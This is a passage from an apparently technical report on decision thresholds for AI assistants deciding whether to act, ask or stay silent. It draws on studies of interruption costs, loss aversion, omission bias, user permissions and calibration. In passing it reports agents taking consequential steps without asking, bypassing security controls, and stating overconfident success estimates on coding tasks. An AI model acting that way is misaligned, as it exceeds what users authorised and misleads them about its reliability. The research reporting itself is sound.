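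Models trained on one worker and tested on the other were 28% and 32% accurate, worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on both workers and a third worker scored 55% and 66%, so pooling hurt the predictions for the first worker but not for the second. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some people did not mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive. An assistant can therefore start with a default cost but needs to adjust it for each user.

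The cost also changes quickly for the same person. Achloptas and Horvitz reanalysed the two workers' tapes in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*. One worker, a program manager, was in the high-cost state 20% of the time, for an average of 21 seconds before the cost fell. The other, a software developer, was in it 29% of the time, for an average of 202 seconds. A single value of *c*₀ for either worker would average high-cost and lower-cost moments together.

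These dollar values measure the disruption from an alert, so they cover *c*₀ and the part of *L* that comes from being interrupted, but not the damage done by an email to the wrong client. For *c*₁, the designer needs the cost of delay. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) keeps this separate from the cost of the alert. In its simplest version, a message loses value at a constant rate until the user reads it. If a wanted action loses 2 cents of value a minute, the user takes ten minutes to notice the question, and answering it takes 5 cents' worth of effort, *c*₁ is 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 cents.

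In *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005), users put a dollar cost on both kinds of error: letting the phone ring during different kinds of meeting, and sending calls from different groups of people to voicemail. The phone rang only if voicemail would cost more than the interruption. Two members of the team used the system for four months, but there was no formal study of whether it handled their calls well.

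Prices let a designer compare annoyance with financial losses, such as the $31 that Operator spent on eggs. But users don't have to pay the prices they state, so they can exaggerate freely. A dollar also means less to a rich user than to a poor one. This doesn't affect the ratio of two prices from the same person, but averaging prices across users gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. Averaging each user's *L*/*B* avoids that problem.

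Measuring costs in money can also leave out part of what users value. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people $3 for each sliding-block puzzle and deducted 1 cent per second and 5 cents for every move the AI made. Participants either pressed a button for help or received it automatically after an idle period they had chosen. They performed about equally well in both conditions, but had a better opinion of the AI when help came automatically, even if they finished with little money.

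Users can also report the cost at the moment it arises, which avoids relying on memory. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) tested software that occasionally asked people whether they were busy. One participant had valued an interruption at $1 when busy and nothing when free. The four participants used the software for several weeks and found the questions somewhat annoying, so measuring the cost of interruptions this way adds to it. If someone ignored a question while using the computer or talking, the researchers counted them as busy. This is plausible, but it overstates the cost for people who ignore pop-ups even when they are free.

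### Rating imagined systems

Before building a system, a designer can describe its errors to potential users and ask whether they would accept them. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, developed a survey for this purpose. They varied two measures of accuracy: *precision*, the share of a system's alerts that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real events that the system catches. False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall.

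Participants read about an application and how it had performed over a period of time. In one scenario, a home electricity monitor correctly reported 8 of 10 uses of a clothes dryer, missed the other 2 and reported 2 uses that had not happened. Kay and colleagues used counts because people reason better with them than with percentages. They combined four levels of precision with four of recall, from 0.5 to 1.0, to make 16 scenarios for each application. For each scenario, participants rated on seven-point scales whether the accuracy was acceptable, whether the system would be useful and whether they would start using it.

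In the first study, 26 participants rated the electricity monitor, an app for locating colleagues, and a burglar alarm that texted the owner when a stranger entered. The other 24 rated the same alarm and a version that called the police. Kay and colleagues then estimated how much weight people put on precision, on a scale from 0 (only recall matters) to 1 (only precision matters), with 0.5 meaning that both matter equally.

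In the second group, the weight on precision was 0.53 for the alarm that called the police and 0.42 for the one that sent a text. People were less willing to accept false alarms when each one brought the police to the house, even though the detector was equally accurate. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence that people put precision first for the police alarm, because the plausible range for the police alarm's weight included 0.5. The text alarm's weight was 0.30 in the first group, but the two estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible.

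It is tempting to treat 0.53 against 0.47 as the ratio of *L* to *B*, but the weight is not a cost ratio. The formula that best fitted the ratings was

precision^α × recall^(1 − α),

where α is the weight on precision. Let *H* be the number of correct alerts and *F* the number of false alarms. Precision is *H*/(*H* + *F*), and recall is proportional to *H* as long as the number of real events is fixed. The score is therefore proportional to

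*H* / (*H* + *F*)^α.

For small changes, the number of extra correct alerts needed to make up for one extra false alarm is

α × precision / (1 − α × precision).

With fixed costs this number would be *L*/*B*, whatever the system's accuracy. Here it rises with precision.

| Alarm | Weight α | Correct alerts per false alarm at precision 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the police | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
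| Sends a text | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The same weight of 0.53 can therefore give an action threshold of 0.26 or 0.48, depending on the system's current precision. The ratings are also for a whole system, whereas *L* is the loss from a single wrong action.

A designer can get a cost ratio from such a survey by finding pairs of scenarios that users rate as equally acceptable. Suppose they rate a system with 10 correct alerts and 5 false alarms the same as one with 8 correct alerts and 1 false alarm. Two more correct alerts then make up for four more false alarms, so *L*/*B* is 0.5 over that range. Kay and colleagues recommend showing each person no more than eight scenarios per application, because participants found 16 too many. They estimate that 20 to 25 people per application are enough.

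In their second study, Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts of the weather apps and websites they used, and then to rate hypothetical versions of one of them. The researchers knew how accurate the real forecasts for Seattle had been, so they could compare ratings of real and hypothetical forecasts at the same accuracy. People found the real forecasts more acceptable than equally accurate hypothetical ones, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings of real forecasts less.

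A survey done in advance may therefore make users look stricter than they will be. Part of the gap could also exist because people who found a forecast unacceptable had probably stopped using it. The survey was only slightly useful for predicting individual ratings, with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.09 for always guessing the middle rating.

The study also shows that asking people which error is worse doesn't reveal how much worse they think it is. When asked directly, 88% of respondents said that unpredicted rain was worse than a forecast of rain that never came. But the estimated weight on precision was 0.46, which favors recall only slightly.

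Users may also change their minds about whether they wanted help. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that watches a user's surroundings and offers help, such as comparing prices while the user shops. Some of the assistant's apparent false alarms came at moments users had not marked as suitable for help, but users might still find the help reasonable when they saw it. If they do, a designer who counts every offer at an unmarked moment as an error will overestimate how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm it does.

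### Watching what users choose

People don't always know what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied when people want an AI to draft an email. They used GPT-5 to write 16 scenarios combining two levels of each of four factors: urgency, writing difficulty, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine or novel. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work each saw 15 pairs and chose the scenario in which they would rather have a draft, making 750 choices in all. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

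Participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But in their choices, the effort of writing correlated at 0.597 with how strongly they preferred a draft for a scenario, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. The sender's importance and the type of request each correlated at 0.244, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 scenarios. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their explanations afterwards.

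Lai and colleagues then tested how well different weights predicted the choices.

| Basis for the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What users chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behavior instead of asking users for their preferences. But the differences are small, and the comparison is biased toward behavior. The weights in the last row come from the same choices used to test them, and the 40% and 30% in the first row exaggerate the gap between urgency and effort, which were nearly tied. The choices were also between written scenarios, so they don't show how people would behave with a real inbox.

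The finding is still a good reason not to assume that a user in a hurry gains more from help. But it doesn't provide a value for *L*/*B*, because participants always chose which of two emails should get a draft and never weighed a useful draft against an unwanted one.

Users' choices about settings can put limits on that ratio. Suppose an assistant adds appointments unasked, and 80% of them are wanted. If a user who knows how to turn the feature off leaves it on, and is choosing sensibly, 0.8*B* is at least 0.2*L*, so *L*/*B* is at most 4. If the user turns it off, the ratio is probably above 4. But people often leave settings alone without thinking, so switching a feature off is stronger evidence than leaving it on.

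### When stated and revealed costs disagree

The designer should first check that both methods measured the same thing. A user who says an unwanted email is ten times as bad as a wanted one is good may be thinking of emails to clients, while the log contains mostly notes to close colleagues. Estimating separate costs for the two kinds of email may remove the disagreement.

If users' stated costs still disagree with the costs their behavior implies, behavior is the better guide for frequent, minor errors, such as a needless question or a short delay. Users can react to these immediately, and they happen often enough to give the designer plenty of data. Stated costs are the better guide for rare, serious errors. A log may contain no case of an assistant wrongly deleting a folder of photos, and it would be indefensible to wait for one just to measure its cost.

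Approvals are weak evidence that an action did little harm, because users may approve without thinking. The approvals in Yan's simulated day may reflect such inattention, so a designer can't conclude from them that overreach was harmless. If a user has explicitly forbidden an action, the assistant should not treat the user's later behavior as permission.

For the remaining cases, the designer can calculate the best option under both the stated and the revealed costs. Suppose a user's answers put *L* at 9 and their behavior suggests 3, with *B* = 1, *c*₁ = 0.2 and *c*₀ = 0.1. The ask–act threshold is 0.98 if *L* is 9 and 0.94 if *L* is 3, so the disagreement matters only when the goal probability is between those values. At 0.95, asking is worth 0.755 either way, while acting is worth 0.80 if *L* is 3 and 0.50 if *L* is 9. Asking therefore loses 0.045 if *L* is 3, and acting loses 0.255 if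 *L* is 9. The assistant should ask unless the designer is at least 85% sure that *L* is 3.

Lai and colleagues also suggest showing users what their behavior reveals about their preferences. The assistant could tell this user how many questions it would have asked last month under each set of error costs, and which wrong actions those questions would have prevented. The user can then choose between two records of actual emails, which is easier than judging whether a mistake is three or nine times as bad as a success is good.

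## Setting thresholds when failures weigh far more than successes

A user may take for granted the appointments an assistant schedules well, but remember for months the one that wasted an afternoon. The *failure weight*, λ, is how many times more heavily a user counts an outcome felt as a failure than an equally large success. If λ is 5, one unit of harm from a failure cancels five units of benefit.

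Users can feel a needless question or a missed chance to help as a failure too, and these move the thresholds differently, so a high λ is not necessarily a reason for the assistant to do less. Tang and colleagues weight interruptions, questions, wrong actions and lost privacy separately. The examples below use a single λ and vary the outcomes it multiplies.

### Which outcomes count as failures

In the running example, *B* and *L* both equal 1, the delay cost *c*₁ is 0.2 and the needless-question cost *c*₀ is 0.1. The table shows how the thresholds change as λ rises.

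| λ | *p**, if misses don't count | *p**, if misses count | Silence–ask, if only wrong actions count | Silence–ask, if needless questions count too | Silence–ask, if misses count as well | Ask–act, in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
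| 20 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

Suppose first that the user counts only wrong actions as failures. λ then multiplies *L* and nothing else:

*p** = λ*L* / (*B* + λ*L*)

Like a larger *L*, this makes the assistant ask in some cases where it would otherwise act, and it leaves the silence–ask threshold at 0.11. At a goal probability of 0.95, for example, the assistant should act at once if λ is 2 and ask first if λ is 5.

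If the user also counts needless questions as failures, λ multiplies *c*₀ as well:

silence–ask threshold = λ*c*₀ / (*B* − *c*₁ + λ*c*₀)

The threshold between staying silent and asking rises from 0.11 to 0.71, so the assistant stays silent in some cases where it used to ask. At a goal probability of 0.6, the user probably wants the appointment, but the assistant should say nothing once λ is above 12. There is always some range of probabilities where asking is worthwhile, because λ cancels out of *c*₀/*L*. The left side of the condition for asking, *c*₁/*B* + *c*₀/*L* < 1, therefore stays at 0.3.

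Misses pull the other way. A right action can bring a gain, such as a few saved seconds, and it can also prevent a loss, such as a missed meeting. Call the gain *G* and the avoided loss *M*, and let each be 0.5, so that *B* is still 1 when λ is 1. If the user counts misses as failures too, λ multiplies *M* along with *L* and *c*₀:

*p** = λ*L* / (*G* + λ*M* + λ*L*)

As λ grows, *G* matters less, and *p** approaches *L*/(*M* + *L*) = 1/1.5, or 0.67. It levels off there because λ magnifies the user's dislike of misses as much as their dislike of wrong actions. If the whole benefit were an avoided loss, λ would cancel and *p** would stay at 0.50 however large λ became.

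The ask–act threshold is nearly the same in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on *B*.

It does depend on the delay cost, which a user might also feel as a failure. Someone who resents confirming an appointment they obviously wanted would multiply *c*₁ by λ. If misses don't count, asking is then worthwhile only while 0.2λ + 0.1 < 1, or λ < 4.5.

A designer therefore can't set the threshold from a user's λ alone. If λ is 10 and the assistant can't ask, the threshold should be 0.91 for a user who doesn't mind misses and 0.65 for one who hates them.

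### Expectations and misses

Whether a miss feels like a loss depends on what the user compares it with, which economists call the *reference point*. One theory says the reference point is the status quo, and another says it is what the person expected. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) tested the second theory in two experiments with 1,524 people.

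In one of them, 500 people decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a row and otherwise got a fixed sum, usually $20 in one condition and usually nothing in the other. The fixed sum didn't depend on how much they transcribed, so it could affect their effort only by changing what they expected to earn.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues had already measured how heavily each person weighed losses against gains. Changing the expectation had a larger effect on people who weighed losses more, as the theory predicts. But some results didn't fit, and the researchers think the status quo and other influences may also matter.

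If expectations work the same way for assistants, the right threshold changes with use. A new user doesn't expect help, so the assistant's silence doesn't feel like a loss. After the assistant has been adding appointments automatically for six months, the same user relies on it, and a missing appointment does feel like a loss. With λ at 5, that change lowers *p** from 0.83 to 0.63, so a threshold that suited the first week will be too cautious later.

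### How much more losses weigh than gains

The values of 5, 10 and 20 in the table are only illustrations. Economists have estimated λ many times, mostly from people's choices between gambles, because *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is central to behavioral economics. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

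Other estimates are mostly lower. The blog Healthcare Economist (2024) compares this result with three others. Tversky and Kahneman's well-known 1992 estimate was 2.25. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) analysed 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and got 1.49 from one model and 1.73 from another. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) got 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and got 1.07 for gambles with equal gains and losses in no particular order, which is too close to 1 to count as evidence of loss aversion.

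The next table applies these estimates to the running example, on the assumption that only wrong actions count as failures.

| Estimate | λ | Action threshold *p** | Ask–act threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss aversion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 1.49 to 1.73 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
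| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Even the highest estimate of loss aversion gives an ask–act threshold of only 0.91, so loss aversion alone can't justify a threshold of 0.99. For that, the wrong action has to do far more harm than the right one does good, and that harm should be counted in *L*. If *L* comes from users' own trade-offs, it already includes their loss aversion, so λ should stay at 1 to avoid counting it twice.

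The researchers disagree partly about method. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers experiments by Zeif and Yechiam (2022), who found loss aversion when they repeated an earlier study's design. But in five studies with 2,001 people, they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts of money.

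A needless question is also a small loss, so if small losses carry no extra weight, λ shouldn't multiply *c*₀, and the silence–ask threshold should stay near 0.11. The evidence only suggests this, because it concerns money rather than annoyance. The brand-choice estimates are a little closer to software use, but a shopper comparing products isn't dealing with someone else's mistake.

People also vary widely around the average. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that about three quarters of the participants in both of their experiments were loss-averse and about a quarter were gain-seeking, with a λ below 1. They also cite work by Chapman and others, according to which up to 59% of the general population behaves in a gain-seeking way.

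Suppose three quarters of an assistant's users have a λ of 2.5 and the rest have a λ of 0.5. The mean is 2, which gives an action threshold of 0.67. The right threshold is 0.71 for the first group and 0.33 for the second, so using 0.67 for everyone is nearly right for most users but far too high for a quarter of them. Setting λ separately for each user avoids this error.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

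People also tend to judge harm from an act more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. If users judge assistants this way, a false alarm will seem worse to them than an equally harmful miss.

The bias toward judging omissions less harshly than acts is easy to find. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants judged twelve kinds of wrongdoing, each once as an act and once as an omission. They rated the omission less wrong for eleven kinds and gave it a shorter prison sentence for eleven.

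But the size of the gap varied widely. For euthanasia, the average sentence was 15 months for the act and 10 for the omission, a ratio of 1.5. For buying sex, it was 3.3 months for the act and 0.17 for the omission, a ratio of about 19. A designer can't use these figures to choose a multiplier for unwanted calendar entries.

It is also unclear whether users apply omission bias to their own decisions. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports a laboratory experiment on generosity that found no omission effect in what people chose to do, but suggests that one might still exist in how people judge others. An assistant's user is judging another's conduct, so they may object to an action they would have taken themselves on the same odds.

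Much of the bias probably arises because someone who acts seems to have caused the harm more than someone who stood by. Both *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* and *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* cite earlier research for this.

*Inferences about moral character* also predicted, again from earlier studies, that people would praise active help more than help through inaction. This complicates the case for a higher threshold. If users give an assistant extra credit for the good it does as well as extra blame for the harm, *B* grows along with *L*. When both grow by the same factor, *p** doesn't change. A designer who multiplies only *L* is assuming that users give extra blame for harmful actions but no extra credit for helpful ones.

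### Which errors users mind more

Experiments with assistants are better evidence than examples about gambles or crimes. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested the two kinds of error directly with a Scheduling Assistant, a program much like LookOut. It ran in a copy of the Outlook inbox and highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests. Clicking a highlight gave the user a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the date and time by hand.

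Each participant handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions classified half of the emails correctly, finding five meeting requests and ignoring five other messages. One version made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses. Kocielnik and colleagues expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as practitioners generally assumed. They recruited 400 people and analysed data from the 325 who passed the attention checks.

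The results contradicted the hypothesis.

| Version | Perceived accuracy (0 to 10) | Acceptance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight false alarms, two misses | 7.09 | 5.65 |
| Two false alarms, eight misses | 5.75 | 5.12 |

Before using the assistant, the two groups expected about the same accuracy from it and were about equally willing to accept it. Kocielnik and colleagues think the difference comes from how much work it takes to recover from each error. A reader can ignore a wrong highlight, but a missed request means reading more carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand.

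The accuracy ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting", so participants could reasonably have rated the share of requests found. That share was 5 out of 7 (71%) for the version with more false alarms and 5 out of 13 (38%) for the version with fewer. The first version's average rating of 7.09 out of 10 nearly matches its 71%.

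By the same arithmetic, one group had seven genuine requests to deal with, two of them without help, and the other had thirteen, eight of them without help. The second group's lower acceptance could come partly from having more meetings to schedule.

Still, the result is hard to explain if misses don't count as failures. Compared with silence, both versions provided the same five useful highlights, and one added far fewer false alarms, so it should have done better. Participants must have held the misses against it, or at least the work the misses left them. In terms of λ, this is the case where *p** levels off.

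Expectations also mattered. Some participants first saw a statement of the assistant's accuracy, an explanation with examples, or a slider for trading misses against false alarms. Among users of the version with eight misses, average acceptance was 5.23 for those who saw one of these and 4.56 for those who saw none. The other version showed no reliable difference. The comparison groups had only 58 and 23 people, but the result fits the idea that a miss bothers users more when they expected help.

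Kocielnik and colleagues limit their claim that misses are worse than false alarms to assistants that leave the final decision to the user and whose false alarms take little effort to deal with. Where errors are critical, they recommend considering the severity of the consequences instead of the workload. An agent that emails a client on its own is well outside what their experiment tested.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) found that consequences had the largest effect on how people rated a simulated AI. Participants watched sequences of images from railway tracks in which the AI was supposed to highlight every person, and rated how well it did from 0 to 100. In the second of three experiments, 33 people gave an average of 95.1 for perfect detection, 78.8 when the AI highlighted an object by mistake, and 65.3 when it missed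 someone.

Most of that gap came from misses of people in danger. The average rating was 38.3 when the AI missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train, and 80.1 when the person it missed was far away and clear of the tracks. Only two of the 48 sequences had a wrongly highlighted object in the train's path, so Müller also compared misses and false alarms outside the path. In that comparison, participants rated misses below false alarms only when the person or object was close to the train.

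An instruction video had told participants that the AI only had to detect people and could not assess risk, but they still rated it lower because of the danger. Users will probably also judge an assistant by the consequences of its errors, even when it could not have known them. *L* should therefore reflect the actual consequences of a wrong action, however reasonable the guess behind it was.

In Müller's study, the apparent weight of a failure also depended on what participants were asked to rate. They rated each sequence as a whole and each of its ten images individually. Compared with perfect detection, a miss lowered the ratings of whole sequences by 29.8 points but the average of the individual ratings by only 19.4. A designer who asks users about their whole week with an assistant may get a higher λ than one who asks after every action.

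Adding up the effects of separate errors can also mislead. A false alarm alone lowered the average rating by 16.3 points in the second experiment, but a false alarm on top of a miss lowered it by only 6.4 points in the third, from 71.5 to 65.1.

Users' severity ratings support caution about acting when an agent can change files or send messages. Mittal and colleagues surveyed experienced users, who rated the severity of failures from 1 to 5, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. Asking needlessly was among the least severe, at 1.93, while bypassing a security control was the most severe, at 4.24. Taking a consequential step without asking was among the failures that users considered both severe and hard to notice.

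These numbers give an order, not a ratio, so 4.24 against 1.93 doesn't mean "twice as bad". But they suggest that users of such agents don't see a needless question as much of a failure. If so, a high λ makes the assistant ask in some cases where it would otherwise have acted, but doesn't change the threshold between staying silent and asking.

The three studies reached different conclusions about which error is worse because the errors had different consequences. A stray highlight wastes a glance, while a person missed on the tracks could die and an unrequested deletion may be permanent. So λ shouldn't be fixed for all false alarms. A designer who assumes users always mind false alarms more than misses will set the threshold for a highlight too high.

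### Whose weights should count

Sometimes users weigh an error far more heavily than its effects seem to justify. Suppose a user insists that an unwanted appointment is five times as bad as a wanted one is good, but the two are about equal when judged by a record of wasted time and missed meetings. If the assistant can't ask, its threshold for making the appointment is 0.83 using the user's weights and 0.50 using the recorded losses. In 100 cases with a goal probability of 0.75, an assistant using the user's weights would leave 75 wanted appointments unmade to avoid 25 unwanted ones.

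The best argument for basing the threshold on the losses is that people can make themselves worse off by trying not to cause harm. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children. The disease threatens far more harm than the vaccine, but any harm from the vaccine would result from the parents' own action. The child bears the extra risk. An assistant with the same bias can leave its user with more missed meetings than they would accept if they saw the total.

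Users may also give a failure too much weight if they have never experienced it. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. However, the first group rated their own incidents and the second rated imagined ones, so the real incidents may have been milder than the imagined ones.

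The argument for using the user's own weights is that the asymmetry may reflect a value rather than a mistake. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* describes the same reluctant parents, some of whom know perfectly well that the vaccine is safer but think creating a risk is morally more serious than letting one stand. It argues that this morality and one concerned with consequences defend different values, and that psychologists have no authority to choose between them. Software designers don't have that authority either. A user who would rather miss a meeting because they forgot it than because of something their assistant did is not miscalculating.

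Each argument is right about some users, and the designer can often find out which one applies to a user by showing them the trade-off. A user who has seen the 75 appointments and still wants the threshold at 0.83 should have it. Until then, the recorded losses are the better basis for the default threshold for small, reversible actions, because most users have never thought about the trade-off.

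Complaints are a poor guide in either case, because a false alarm is visible and a miss usually isn't. A designer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to prefer misses, however harmful they are. People do respond to that incentive. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which participants let a selfish default stand more often when someone present could punish them. Tang and colleagues likewise warn against treating trust and acceptance as goals to maximise, since they are only evidence for the designer to interpret.

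### When to require permission instead

Raising *L* or λ moves the ask–act threshold closer to 1 but never to 1. An assistant that is confident enough will therefore still act without asking, which makes a threshold the wrong kind of rule for some actions.

One weakness is that a large value elsewhere in the formula can cancel the protection that a large *L* provides. With *L* at 20 and a delay cost of 0.2, the ask–act threshold is 0.99. If a shopping agent comes to believe that the delay cost is 10, perhaps because a seller's website has a countdown on it, the threshold drops to 0.67. When an assistant can't ask, a high estimate of the benefit, *B*, has the same effect. Its action threshold is 0.95 when it estimates *B* at 1, but 0.50 when it estimates *B* at 20.

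Tang and colleagues avoid this by removing forbidden actions from the comparison. An option *a* stays in, or is *admissible*, if it passes two tests:

- *a* is among the actions that the user has permitted;
- Pr(loss from *a* > *H*) ≤ ε.

*H* is the point at which a loss becomes unacceptable, and ε is the highest probability of a loss exceeding *H* that the designer will tolerate. Neither test includes the benefit of acting.

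The first test relies on a record of what the user has authorised: which actions, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified decision by the user to grant, change or withdraw permission alters the record, so the assistant's estimate that the user would agree doesn't count as agreement. Silence always passes this test, and asking for permission can pass even when the action itself doesn't.

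Suppose a user lets an agent delete duplicates from the downloads folder until Friday. The agent is 99.9% sure that the user would also be glad to have an old folder of photographs deleted. It may ask about the photographs, but it may not delete them, however sure it is. The second test can also block a deletion inside the downloads folder. If ε is 0.1% and a file has a 0.5% chance of being the only copy of something irreplaceable, the agent must not delete it, even though it has permission.

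For the first test, the assistant only has to check the record. The second requires it to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. This is as hard as distinguishing 0.98 from 0.99, and a system's stated probability of 0.98 may not be very reliable. Permission is therefore most useful for actions whose thresholds would be closest to 1.

It is also cheap there. Compared with asking, acting at once gains

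*pc*₁ − (1 − *p*)(*L* − *c*₀),

which can never be more than *c*₁. Take *L* = 20 again, with the usual question costs. At a goal probability of 0.995, acting without asking is worth 0.10 more than asking. If the assistant is overconfident and the true probability is 0.95, acting is worth 0.81 less. Overestimating the probability by less than five points costs eight times what a correct estimate would have gained.

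Designers should thus require permission when an action goes beyond what the user has authorised. They should also require it when a mistake would be severe or irreversible and a short delay would do little harm. Thresholds remain better for highlights, unsaved drafts and similar actions, where always asking would remove much of the benefit. An undo function or a preview can reduce *L* enough to move an action from the first group to the second.

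Users seem to want such limits. When Mittal and colleagues asked what people would change after a failure, those describing an agent that had overstepped its authority tended to mention its permissions. Across all kinds of failure, though, people who had only imagined the problem proposed permission changes more often than people who had experienced it. Those who had experienced it were more likely to rewrite their instructions or check the work themselves.

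A permission rule doesn't require the assistant to ask about every action it may not take on its own. Careless approvals like those in Yan's simulated day do serious harm when the action is dangerous. If users approve a tenth of unwanted actions and *L* is 20, the expected loss from a needless question rises from 0.1 to 2.1, and the silence–ask threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.72. Below that probability, the assistant should stay silent.

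Urgent cases need a different solution because the user may be unreachable when the assistant has to decide. Someone who wants an assistant to shut off the water if a pipe bursts while they are away can authorise this in advance, for that valve and that purpose. The assistant can then act at once, without having to use the size of the benefit to justify acting.

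## Estimating the probability that the user wants the action

An assistant with well-chosen thresholds still chooses badly if its goal probability is wrong. Suppose *B* is 1 and *L* is 10, so the action threshold is 0.91. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.95 expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 each time it acts. If users want the action in only 80% of such cases, the average result is 0.80 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2, and users would be better off if the assistant did nothing.

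Such errors do more harm as *L* grows. Overestimating the probability by *e* overstates the value of acting by *e*(*B* + *L*), which is 11*e* here. It overstates the value of asking by only *e*(*B* − *c*₁ + *c*₀), or 0.9*e* with the usual values of *c*₀ and *c*₁. The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 therefore reduces the value of acting by 1.65 and the value of asking by 0.135.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers often measure it by *expected calibration error*. They group cases by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of successes, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Zero error means perfect calibration, but useless estimates can achieve it too. If 70% of an assistant's actions are right, assigning every action a probability of 0.7 yields zero error, but the assistant will then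 make the same choice every time.

The estimate therefore also has to be higher when the action is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right action gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Trained classifiers

LookOut got its probability from a classifier trained on labelled emails. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) trained one for agents that use software tools. Three small Llama 3 models turned requests into calls to 50 tools, and the classifier estimated how likely each call was to be right. It used the probability the model assigned to the text of the call and how closely each intermediate layer's output resembled the final call. The idea was that a call that takes shape gradually across the layers is more likely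 to be right than one that changes drastically in the last few.

The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 labelled examples and tested it on 750. They scored each estimate by the utility of acting on it, with 1 for a right call and 0 for no call. When a wrong call scores −9, the action threshold is 0.9. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Source of the probability | Calibration error | Utility if a wrong call costs 1 | Utility if it costs 9 |
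|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Best classifier | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

Recalibration made the model's own probability about as well calibrated as the classifier's, but with the higher penalty for errors, it did no better than an agent that never acts. The classifier did slightly better because it could identify a few safe calls. But it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal layers, which most commercial services don't provide.

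### Stated confidence

A designer without that access can ask the model how sure it is. The model's answer is a different signal from the probabilities it assigns to its words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable, so a good result for one is not evidence of a good result for the other.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents' stated confidence on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent wrote a fix, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it worked.

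| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

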